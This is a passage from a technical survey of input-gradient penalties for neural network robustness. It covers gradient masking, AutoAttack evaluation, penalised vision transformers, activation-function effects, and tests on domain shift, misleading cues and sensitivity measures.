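Neither study compared the penalty with a strong alternative defence. Jakubovitz and Giryes's adversarial training raised the DeepFool ratio on CIFAR-10 only from 1.21% to 1.23%, so it barely worked as a defence. Later adversarial training used multi-step attacks and was much stronger. Penalised networks still failed at larger radii on ImageNet, as Finlay and Oberman's did at 8/255. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues wrote that the penalty was "commonly believed to be a much inferior approach".

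### Gradient masking

Researchers also had reason to distrust good robustness results. Most attacks follow the input gradient to increase the loss, so they fail when the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction, even if a small change to the input would fool the network. Such a network looks robust but isn't, a problem called gradient masking.

Ross and Doshi-Velez found a clear case in defensive distillation, a defence that divides the logits by a "temperature" of 50 during training but not afterwards. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 after the division. Without the division it leads by 250, and a wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-250}$, or $10^{-109}$. That is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero. Then $p - y$ is zero, and so is the input gradient. On MNIST and notMNIST, the single-step attack usually left the images unchanged, so the network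 classified them as well as before. But images made to fool a different network still fooled the distilled one.

A gradient penalty raises the same suspicion, because it shrinks the gradients that attacks rely on. A small gradient doesn't by itself stop the usual attacks on individual pixel values, which use only the signs of the gradient's entries, so $(3, -4)$ and $(0.003, -0.004)$ lead to the same attack. But a network could be flat at each image and steep a short distance away, and its gradient at the image would then be a poor guide to which changes do the most damage.

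AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, guards against this by searching in four different ways:

- A multi-step attack raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size.
- A targeted version pushes the image towards particular wrong classes. Its loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so making all the logits larger or smaller has no effect.
- A boundary attack looks for the nearest point at which the prediction changes to a chosen wrong class.
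- The Square attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Robustness under this test is strong evidence against gradient masking, but it doesn't rule out a better attack.

### A strong penalty on a vision transformer

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from Swin-B, a vision transformer, with weights from ordinary ImageNet training. They trained it for another 100 epochs to minimise

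$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{4}{255},\quad \sigma = 0.225.$$

The L1 norm suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, and σ converts the attack radius to the scale of the preprocessed pixels. To first order, $L + r\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ is the highest loss within radius $r$. Dividing the objective by 0.8 gives $r = 1.5\varepsilon$, so the penalty corresponds to attacks of 6/255, somewhat larger than those in the main test. Because the norm is not squared, this radius stays fixed as the gradient shrinks.

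The network was trained without any attacked images. The comparison network started from the same weights and was trained with the best adversarial training recipe published at the time, using three-step attacks of 4/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at three radii.

| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
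| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At 4/255 the penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's accuracy. At smaller radii the two methods were almost equal, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training at those radii might have done better. They also ran a 100-step attack at radii up to 32/255, and the penalised network stayed within ten points of the adversarially trained one at every radius.

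Both defences substantially reduce accuracy on clean images. The penalty raised the error rate from 15.8% to 22.2%, or about 40% more mistakes. A user who doesn't expect attacks would need a large benefit elsewhere, for example on shifted data, to justify that loss.

Several checks make masking an unlikely explanation for the result. Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks from 100 to 200 raised their success rate by only 0.02%, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08%. The penalised network also correctly classified 63.6% of attacked images made with the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% when a 100-step attack used its own gradients. If its gradients had been misleading, the images made with the other network should have fooled it more often.

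Single-step adversarial training on the same architecture, by contrast, kept pace with the penalty until about epoch 43 and then collapsed. At epoch 57 its accuracy was 52% under single-step attacks but below 10% under a 100-step attack. Single-step training takes the least compute of any form of adversarial training, with one fewer pass per batch than the penalty, but for large radii the penalty gives robustness to multi-step attacks that single-step training doesn't.

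On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 variant and attacks of 8/255, the penalty again came close to adversarial training under AutoAttack (39.6% compared with 42.1%) and had much better clean accuracy (77.7% compared with 69.8%). This comparison makes the penalty look better than it should, because the adversarial training here was probably far from its best. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network had 83.7% clean accuracy and 54.0% under their attacks of the same size.

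### What the penalty changed near the images

In theory, the loss could have a small slope at the training images and still become steeper just outside them. In this experiment the penalty reduced the curvature of the loss even more than its slope. On validation images, the average L2 norm of the input gradient fell from 28.7 to 0.31, and the average largest curvature, measured by the spectral norm of the matrix of second derivatives, from about a million to 0.79. The adversarially trained network had almost the same values, 0.31 and 0.75.

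The ratio of curvature to slope averaged about 10,000 in the ordinary network and 2.15 in the penalised one. By the rough rule $t = 2g/c$, the distance at which the curvature term overtakes the slope term grew from 0.0002 to about 0.9. The objective doesn't directly penalise this ratio. The longer distance is some evidence that a strong penalty doesn't just flatten tiny spots around the training images.

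The flat region is still limited in size. An attack that changes every value of an ImageNet image by 4/255 has an L2 length of about 6. As Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images in the direction of an attack, the loss, its slope and its curvature all rose faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. This probably explains most of the accuracy gap at 4/255. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty on attacked images raised its accuracy under attack from 56.1% to 56.5%. Penalising the gradient at images with added Gaussian noise raised the penalised network's accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%.

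A stronger penalty also closes little of the gap. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the loss's weight from 0.8 to 0.6 increased the ratio between them from 1.5 to 2.3. Accuracy under attack rose to 52.5%, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. No other strength tested gave more than 52.5% under attack, so on ImageNet, as on CIFAR-10, strengthening the penalty past some point lowers both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

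### ReLU networks collapse under a strong penalty

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues asked why their penalty worked so much better than earlier ones that looked very similar. They suspected the activation function. Older image networks mostly use ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns all others into zero. Swin-B uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

To test this, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with one of two smooth functions, GELU or SiLU. The swap reduced accuracy to zero, so they retrained the network for three epochs, and did the same for the ReLU version. Then they trained each version for 50 epochs with either the penalty or adversarial training. They held the batch normalisation statistics fixed to isolate the effect of the activation. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

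| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

The penalty ruined the network's performance with ReLU but nearly matched adversarial training with a smooth activation. Switching from ReLU to GELU raised accuracy under attack by 23 points for the penalty and by one point for adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images was again well below the roughly 76% that an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches.

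A network with a single unit shows what goes wrong. Let $f(x) = \phi(wx+b)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. The derivative with respect to the input is $w\phi'(wx+b)$, so the squared penalty and its derivative with respect to the bias are

$$R = w^2\,\phi'(wx+b)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial b} = 2w^2\,\phi'(wx+b)\,\phi''(wx+b).$$

Training therefore needs the second derivative $\phi''$.

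1. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist and software sets it to zero.
2. Take $w = 1$, $x = 0$ and $b = 0.1$. The unit is on and the penalty is 1. Lowering $b$ to −0.1 would switch the unit off and remove the penalty entirely, but the computed derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, so training has no reason to try.
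3. Training does get a derivative with respect to $w$, which favours a smaller weight. It can weaken a unit that is on, but it can't work out that switching it off would help.
4. When an update happens to switch a unit on or off, the penalty jumps, and the derivatives gave no warning of the jump.

With GELU, the same change in $b$ lowers the penalty smoothly from 0.34 to 0.18. The derivative at $b = 0.1$ is about 0.92, so gradient descent lowers the bias, which reduces the penalty.

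*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) shows more generally that, in a ReLU network, a penalty on the derivatives of the logits gives no training signal to any bias in any layer. A penalty on the gradient of the loss gives the biases a signal, but only through the prediction errors $p - y$.

Etmann nevertheless expected little trouble in practice, because training averages the penalty over a batch. Units switch on or off at different weight values for different images, so the average has many small jumps instead of a few large ones. But the computed derivative still misses these jumps. If the penalties of 100 images each drop from 1 to 0 at a different value of some bias, their average falls in steps of 0.01, and its computed derivative is still zero almost everywhere. Etmann's demonstration used a network with just 13 hidden units that learned a sine curve.

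A different kind of penalty gives more direct evidence about the second derivative. In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. Without the penalty, ResNet-50 reached 76.8% on ImageNet with either GELU or ReLU activations. The penalty raised accuracy with GELU and lowered it with ReLU.

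They then changed only the second derivative. One version used ReLU but replaced its second derivative during training with a smooth bump around zero, and it performed nearly as well as GELU. Another used GELU with its second derivative set to zero, and it did about as badly as ReLU. So ReLU's missing second derivative caused most of the problem. Repeating the experiment with a penalty on the input gradient would show whether the same explanation applies there, and it would take only a few lines of code.

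Methods that take actual steps avoid the difficulty, because a step can cross a kink to where the slope is different. Dauphin and colleagues give this as the reason that sharpness-aware minimisation, which moves the weights a short way before computing the gradient, works with both activations. It would also explain why adversarial training works with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman's finite differences also evaluate the loss at a second point, so ReLU may be less of a problem for their version of the penalty than for double backpropagation, but a direct comparison is needed to confirm this.

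Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that even networks with smooth activations collapsed with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate. The input gradient's L1 norm averages about 3,900 in an ordinary Swin-B, so at full weight the penalty term would start at 70 or more, while the cross-entropy loss is around 1. The norm then falls roughly a hundredfold during training. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam keeps the steps a reasonable size throughout by scaling each update according to the recent size of the derivatives. For Swin-B, the researchers also started from a learning rate of only 0.00001 and raised the penalty's weight from zero over the first five epochs.

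The optimiser can't explain the ReLU result, since all the ResNet-50 versions used the same one. But the experiment tested only one training recipe at one high penalty strength. Earlier ReLU networks trained well with milder penalties, which suggests that ReLU limits how strong the penalty can be, at least with double backpropagation.

### What this means for the earlier results on corruptions

Hoffman and colleagues saw no benefit against white noise on ImageNet, and Kireev and colleagues found that the penalty helped less than half as much as adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C. Both used ResNet-18, which normally has ReLU activations. If ReLU made stronger penalties fail or distorted the weak ones, the method works better than these results indicate.

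It is hard to guess how much they understate it. Kireev and colleagues' penalised network had 93.4% clean accuracy, so it was far from collapsing. Adversarial training also worked best on corruptions at an L2 radius of only 0.1, which suggests that the useful penalties are weak, and ReLU probably does less harm when the penalty is weak. A smooth activation might therefore close only part of the gap. The cleanest test would repeat their experiment with GELU instead of ReLU over the same range of penalty strengths, and report each corruption separately.

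Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as one kind of small distribution shift but tested no other kind, so their results can't show whether a strongly penalised Swin-B is more robust to fog, a new camera or a new place. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of these networks on ImageNet-C, and no published challenge to their adversarial robustness results.

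Later work has mostly taken other approaches. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the largest L2 norm of any row of the Jacobian, which limits the sensitivity of the most sensitive logit. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this improved clean accuracy and accuracy under single-step and multi-step gradient attacks, though these attacks are less reliable than AutoAttack at detecting gradient masking. *Shortcut Invariance* uses GELU because part of its penalty depends on second derivatives that would vanish with ReLU. *The Matching Principle* uses a vision transformer, a design that also normally uses GELU, but its gain on ImageNet-C may have come from training on noisy images.

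Testing the 2024 networks on ImageNet-C would take little work, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues have released their models. Adversarial training at a similar radius, 8/255, had mixed effects on average accuracy on corrupted images and did badly in fog. A penalty that corresponds to attacks of 6/255 could well show the same pattern, with large gains on noise and large losses on fog and contrast, in addition to the six points already lost on clean images.

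## Tests on natural shifts and misleading cues

There is little direct evidence on how gradient penalties perform under natural shifts. As of December 2026, there seem to be no published results for them on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes), or on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts such as new hospitals and camera locations. In the main direct test, on new image styles, gradient penalties improved results by one to two percentage points over ordinary training. In tests with misleading cues, the penalty helped a great deal on one dataset and made results worse on another.

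Two smaller tests also involved natural shifts. Hoffman and colleagues trained on MNIST digits and tested on USPS digits, where the penalty gained 0.9 points. Sokolić and colleagues tested on hand gestures by people who were not in the training data, where it gained 1.7 points.

### New styles of image

Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021) ran the main test in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*. They used DomainBed, a framework for testing networks on domains they haven't seen in training. The PACS dataset has seven classes of object, shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home has 65 classes, shown in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Each network was trained on three of a dataset's four domains and tested on the fourth.

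Their penalty acts on the Jacobian of the features, which a pre-trained ResNet-18 computes before the final layers turn them into class scores. It also acts at blended images instead of real ones:

1. Draw one image from each training domain.
2. Average the images with random weights that add up to one.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of the features' Jacobian at this blend, multiply it by λ and add it to the loss.

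The blends need no labels. They extend the penalty to the space between domains, which a penalty at the training images doesn't reach directly.

Shui and colleagues derive the method from a bound on the error in the new domain:

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{average training error} + \kappa + \alpha\,\varepsilon.$$

All three quantities use the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For images of the same class, $\kappa$ is an upper bound on the distance between training domains in feature space, and $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the distance from the new domain to the nearest training domain in image space. The factor $\alpha$ is the largest distance between the feature distributions of any two images. With a training error of 5%, $\kappa = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the test error is at most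 30%. Halving $\alpha$ lowers this bound to 20%.

For an ordinary network, however, $\alpha$ is 1 unless the network gives every image the same features, because it maps each image to a single point and two different points never overlap. The argument for flatness works only if the features contain random noise, so that flatter features overlap more. Photographs and sketches also hardly overlap as images, which puts $\varepsilon$ close to 1. The bound therefore motivates the penalty but doesn't guarantee that it helps.

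The table gives average accuracy in percent over the test domains, without and with the penalty. DANN and CDANN train the features to hide which domain an image came from, and CDANN does so separately for each class. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

| Training method | PACS | Office-Home | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.7 → 79.7 | 54.7 → 55.9 | 50.9 → 54.5 |
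| DANN | 79.2 → 81.6 | 56.1 → 58.3 | 51.1 → 55.7 |
| CDANN | 80.3 → 83.3 | 56.3 → 59.1 | 52.2 → 57.7 |
| IRM | 72.6 → 76.0 | 54.6 → 56.9 | 53.7 → 59.9 |

With ordinary training, the penalty raised accuracy on all eight test domains of PACS and Office-Home. The largest gain was on paintings, from 74.2% to 77.4%. Some of the other gains were small compared with the variation between the five runs. On clip art, for example, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 42.1%, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.0. Shui and colleagues chose λ using only the training domains, so the gains don't come from tuning on the test domain. As in other experiments, accuracy fell when the penalty was too strong.

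These results support this version of the penalty more than the usual one. The study doesn't test a penalty at real training images, so it is unclear how much the blending matters. It is also unclear how flat the class scores became, because a network can lower this penalty without changing any prediction by shrinking all its features and enlarging the next layer's weights to match.

### Text

A word can't change by a small amount, so researchers who apply the penalty to text differentiate with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or parts of words). In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder (2024) tested Hoffman and colleagues' penalty on five language models using GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive.

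With 20% of the tokens corrupted, the penalty raised the average score of every model, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. The score of LLaMA-2-7b, one of the two largest models, rose from 78.6 to 80.4. On intact text, its score fell from 86.8 to 85.2 when the penalty was applied to the training texts, and to 86.3 when it was applied to separate unlabelled texts. Random token corruption is a synthetic shift, more like noise in an image than a change of author or topic.

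The JacHess method penalises both the Jacobian and the second derivatives at every layer. A later thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), tests JacHess under changes of domain, such as from IMDb film reviews to the short review sentences of SST-2, and reports consistent gains.

The thesis result doesn't show what a gradient penalty would do on its own, because the second derivatives seem to matter a lot. On intact GLUE text, JacHess raised BERT's average score from 75.2 to 78.3, but only to 76.4 without the second derivatives. For LLaMA-2-7b, the score rose from 86.8 to 89.5 with them and to 87.3 without them.

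### Colour as a misleading cue

ColorMNIST, the third dataset in Shui and colleagues' study, tests a misleading cue directly. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that recognises every digit scores 75%. Each digit is red or green. In the hardest test, colour agrees with the label for 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images.

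In the hardest test, the penalty raised accuracy from 26.8% to 29.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the penalised network still relied heavily on colour. Most of the average gain in the table came from the two easier tests, where accuracy rose from 60.2% to 65.0% and from 65.7% to 69.4%. Even IRM with the penalty reached only 51.2% in the hardest test, about the same as guessing.

### An irrelevant pattern next to the digit

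Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, compared an input-gradient penalty with a new one. They describe the input-gradient penalty as acting on the gradient of the correct class's logit, which is one row of the Jacobian. Their alternative treats the logits as defining a probability density over images, proportional to $\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$, and penalises the gradient of its logarithm:

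$$\nabla_x \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)} = J^{\top}p.$$

This is an average of all the Jacobian's rows, weighted by the predicted probabilities $p$.

One of Yang and colleagues' datasets, BlockMNIST, places a digit and a fixed pattern, the null block, one above the other in random order. The null block is the same for every digit, so a network should ignore it. They measured how much the null block contributes to the logits and call this contribution feature leakage. The table shows results for a fully connected network.

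| Training method | Feature leakage | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 99.1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.46 | 94.6 |
| Density penalty | 2.26 | 93.1 |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 2.31 | 99.0 |

The input-gradient penalty reduced leakage by only 5%, and clean accuracy fell by 4.6 points. On VGG11, a convolutional network, leakage rose from 3.42 to 3.79. Adversarial training reduced leakage almost as much as the density penalty did, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

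Leakage is an imperfect measure of reliance on the null block because it grows with the logits. Halving all of a network's logits would halve its leakage without changing any predictions. Part of any reduction in the table, including the density penalty's, could therefore come from smaller logits.

According to Yang and colleagues, the result is weak because the penalty is tied to the labelled class and so misses features that affect other classes. Suppose that, in an image of a 3, strengthening the null block by one unit leaves the logit for 3 unchanged but raises the logit for 8 by 5. A penalty on the row for 3 doesn't capture this effect. If the network gives 8 a probability of 0.1, the density gradient has a component of $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ in that direction, so the density penalty discourages this sensitivity to the null block.

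This explanation doesn't apply to the more common penalties. The full Jacobian includes the row for 8, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $J^{\top}(p-y)$, also has a component of 0.5 in the example. The explanation is also weak when the network is almost certain of the right answer, because $p$ is then close to $y$ and the density penalty is nearly the same as a penalty on the correct class's row.

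### Hair colour and bird backgrounds

The same study also used two datasets with real misleading cues. In CelebA-Hair, the network must recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and most of the blond people in the training data are women. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the network does worst, such as blond men. Group DRO, another method in the comparison, gives more weight to groups with a high loss. All figures are percentages.

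| Training method | CelebA-Hair, worst group | CelebA-Hair, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.9 ± 8.7 | 94.9 | 62.9 ± 0.1 | 87.7 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 82.7 ± 3.6 | 92.1 | 58.2 ± 1.2 | 85.5 |
| Density penalty | 85.6 ± 5.4 | 92.3 | 63.8 ± 2.8 | 86.5 |
| Group DRO | 59.4 ± 6.0 | 95.0 | 63.6 ± 0.2 | 87.6 |
| Group DRO and density penalty | 83.0 ± 4.7 | 93.6 | 73.8 ± 2.3 | 90.5 |

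The input-gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 33 points on CelebA-Hair and lowered it by 5 on Waterbirds. On CelebA-Hair it did almost as well as the density penalty, so missing the other class's features can't have mattered much there.

In the two-feature example, the penalty favours whichever feature differs more between the classes, which may explain why the results differ. Blond and dark hair differ in brightness over a large area, while the differences between men's and women's faces are often finer. In Waterbirds, the misleading background fills most of the picture. This explanation fits both results, but it was proposed after the results were known and rests on only two datasets.

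The penalised network may also have improved on CelebA-Hair simply by predicting "blond" more often. It would then recognise more blond men and misclassify more dark-haired people, even if it relied on gender as much as before. The 2.8-point fall in overall accuracy is consistent with this explanation. Accuracy for each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender would show whether this happened.

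### Adversarial training as a proxy

The closest available evidence on natural ImageNet shifts comes from adversarial training, which approximates a gradient penalty when the attacks are small. Kireev and colleagues tested it on 100-class versions of three datasets. One of them, Stylized ImageNet, is a synthetic shift that gives photographs the textures of paintings. The table shows accuracy in percent.

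| Training method | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized ImageNet | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 16.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial training (L2) | 86.3 | 5.5 | 33.2 | 17.7 | 48.4 |
| Noise on half the images | 83.8 | 5.7 | 32.6 | 18.9 | 55.2 |

Adversarial training made no difference on ImageNet-R and very little on ImageNet-A. It had gained only 0.9 points on common corruptions, so there was hardly any improvement to transfer. Training with noise is a better test of transfer, because it gained 7.7 points on corruptions but lost 0.6 points on ImageNet-R.

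Kireev and colleagues tuned each method for accuracy on corruptions, so other settings might do better on natural shifts. Still, these results give little reason to expect a gradient penalty to help on ImageNet-R, because the penalty resembles both methods and helped less than either on CIFAR-10-C.

### Do gains on synthetic shifts carry over?

Taori and colleagues found the same lack of transfer across many more models. Among 78 models trained without a robustness method, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 with an $r^2$ of 1.00 and accuracy on ObjectNet with an $r^2$ of 0.95. Most of the models trained for robustness did no better on these datasets than their ImageNet accuracy predicted.

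This is a particular problem for strong gradient penalties. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalised network lost about six points of clean accuracy, so if it follows this trend, it should also lose accuracy on ImageNetV2. To offset that loss, the penalty would have to provide robustness that most methods in the study did not.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but the gains were small. On ImageNetV2-style dataset shifts, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points higher than expected from its clean accuracy, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points lower than expected.

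Differences between neighbouring video frames are the natural shift most like a small perturbation, so the theory behind the penalty is most likely to hold there. On the second of the two video sets, adversarially trained models were on average 4.9 points more accurate than predicted from their clean accuracy. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were still 0.7 points less accurate on that set than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Testing penalised networks on these frames would show whether a weaker penalty can keep the robustness while losing less accuracy.

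Later work has found some transfer. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hendrycks and colleagues in which robustness to synthetic blur also helped on naturally blurred photographs. They also cite a 2021 study by Radford and colleagues in which training on a very large set of captioned images improved accuracy under several kinds of shift. The blur result suggests that transfer is more likely when the natural shift closely resembles the synthetic one. A gradient penalty helped mostly on noise in CIFAR-10-C, so the most promising natural test for it would be photographs from a noisy camera sensor.

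### Smoothing with noise at every layer

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network*, make networks smoother without penalising a gradient directly. Their method, DIPNet, adds Gaussian noise to the input of every layer, during both training and inference, and learns how much to add. Extra terms in the loss keep the noise from shrinking to zero, and another term penalises the variance of the output. The final prediction can average several random runs.

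The variance term is closely related to a Jacobian penalty. If only the network's input receives noise, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then for small noise

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x+\eta)] \approx \operatorname{tr}(J\Sigma J^{\top}).$$

This is the penalty from *The Matching Principle*, applied to the output.

Hao and colleagues tested small fully connected networks on weather records and cargo ship measurements, both tabular data with natural shifts. With all the training data, DIPNet reduced the mean squared error on shifted weather data from 0.0640 to 0.0562 for the smallest network and from 0.0576 to 0.0547 for the largest. On real ship data, the largest network's error fell from 0.0895 to 0.0555. The gains on unshifted weather data were smaller, at 2% to 4%.

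The tests on shifted data compare DIPNet only with ordinary training, so the gain can't be attributed to smaller gradients. It could come from the noise, the averaging, the variance term or a combination of them. Testing a gradient penalty on the same networks would have been a simple addition.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. One ordinary network had a lower error on shifted weather data after training on a third of the data (0.0599) than after training on all of it (0.0647), which suggests results vary considerably between runs. For the weather tests, the researchers used shifted data for validation, though from a different environment than the test data. This could favour DIPNet, which has more settings to tune than ordinary training.

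## Does a small gradient predict accuracy under shift? Comparisons across many models

Researchers can test whether low sensitivity to the input goes with robustness without using a gradient penalty. They train many networks in different ways, measure each one's sensitivity, and check whether the least sensitive networks do best on shifted data. The largest such study of the input gradient covers about 13,000 training runs on CIFAR-10. Networks with small input gradients tended to lose less accuracy on noisy images, but the link was weak and depended on the type of network. A measure based on more natural variations of the input predicted accuracy in new domains much better. Neither finding shows that penalising the gradient would help.

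### Measuring how well two rankings agree

These studies rank the networks by sensitivity and by performance, then compare the rankings using Kendall's τ. For each pair of networks, one checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order. For $n$ networks without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Suppose four networks have input-gradient norms of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and lose 10, 14, 12 and 20 points of accuracy, respectively, on shifted images. In five of the six pairs, the network with the larger gradient loses more accuracy. The exception is the pair with norms 2 and 3, so τ is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

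Identical rankings give a τ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A τ of 0.2 means the measure puts 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. In the results below, a positive τ for a sensitivity measure means less sensitive networks did better.

### The Jacobian and ordinary test accuracy

For *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, varying the size, activation function, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Their main comparison included only networks that fitted the training data perfectly or almost perfectly, 2,160 of them for CIFAR-10. On all four datasets, networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm on test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. This early result made the penalty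 look promising, but the test images came from the training distribution, so the study doesn't cover distribution shift.

It also used the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities. Novak and colleagues report that the Jacobian of the logits, which Hoffman and colleagues later penalised, predicted test performance less well. One likely reason is that the probabilities also reflect the network's confidence. With two classes, the derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to the difference between the logits is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. A large norm can therefore result from low confidence alone, and less confident networks make more mistakes.

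A small derivative doesn't always indicate a correct prediction, because the derivative is just as small when the network confidently gives the right class a probability of 0.001 as when it is confidently correct. Novak and colleagues found that the test images with the largest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. This could be a bigger problem after a shift if the network makes more confident mistakes.

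Another experiment measured the norm of an MNIST network's Jacobian along an ellipse through three training images of different digits. The norm dropped sharply near each training image and was higher in between. A small norm at clean images may therefore be a poor predictor of how the network behaves further from them.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the link to convolutional networks and reports that dropout and batch normalisation reduce both sensitivity and test loss. But Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment is an exception, because dropout gave both the best clean accuracy and the largest Jacobian norm.

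### Smoothness over natural variations

Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, tested a different measure of sensitivity on 3,222 models and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. It works as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled example from the new domain.
2. Make ten altered copies of it with a data augmentation method.
3. Classify the copies and find the most common answer.
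4. Record the share of copies that got this answer, and average this share over the test set.

If a model classifies seven of the ten copies as a cat, its smoothness at that image is 0.7. The reasoning is that real data probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. If so, a classifier needs to be smooth only along this surface, whereas the usual gradient penalty discourages sensitivity in every direction.

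For image classifiers trained on the same domain, smoothness predicted accuracy in a new domain well only when the copies were made in a suitable way. The average τ between smoothness and accuracy was 0.75 with copies made by RandAugment, which applies random combinations of changes such as rotation and altered contrast. It was only 0.21 with copies made by erasing random patches, and 0.20 with flips and crops. A method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence reached 0.54.

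Only 268 of the models classified images, and their domains were limited to CIFAR-10, three similar datasets and three sets of digits. The other models worked with text. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best τ was 0.76 for RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, and 0.53 for convolutional networks trained from scratch. On clinical notes, the best values were lower, at 0.54 and 0.25 respectively. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites the measure, later named neighbourhood invariance, as one that works in new domains where other methods fail, but the clinical results clearly limit that claim.

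Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. If the alterations leave an example's true label unchanged, the model can't classify more of the altered copies correctly than the number that get its most common answer. A model with an average smoothness of 0.7 is therefore right on at most 70% of the copies, and its accuracy on the original examples is probably similar. High smoothness doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since a model that always answers "cat" has a smoothness of 1. The gradient norm doesn't limit accuracy in this way, because a network can lower the norm just by shrinking its logits.

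For classifiers of toy reviews, τ also depended on the size of the alterations, rising to a peak and then falling as the copies became more heavily altered. A derivative describes only infinitely small changes, so it may miss what happens at the distance where τ peaks. Ng and colleagues didn't test the input gradient itself, though, because they wanted a measure that needs only the model's answers.

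### The input gradient on noisy images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, included the norm of the input gradient among 40 possible predictors. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, namely a simple three-layer network, a 32-layer ResNet and Network in Network (NiN). The runs differed in optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed, and the NiN runs also differed in depth and width. They computed each predictor using only the original CIFAR-10 data.

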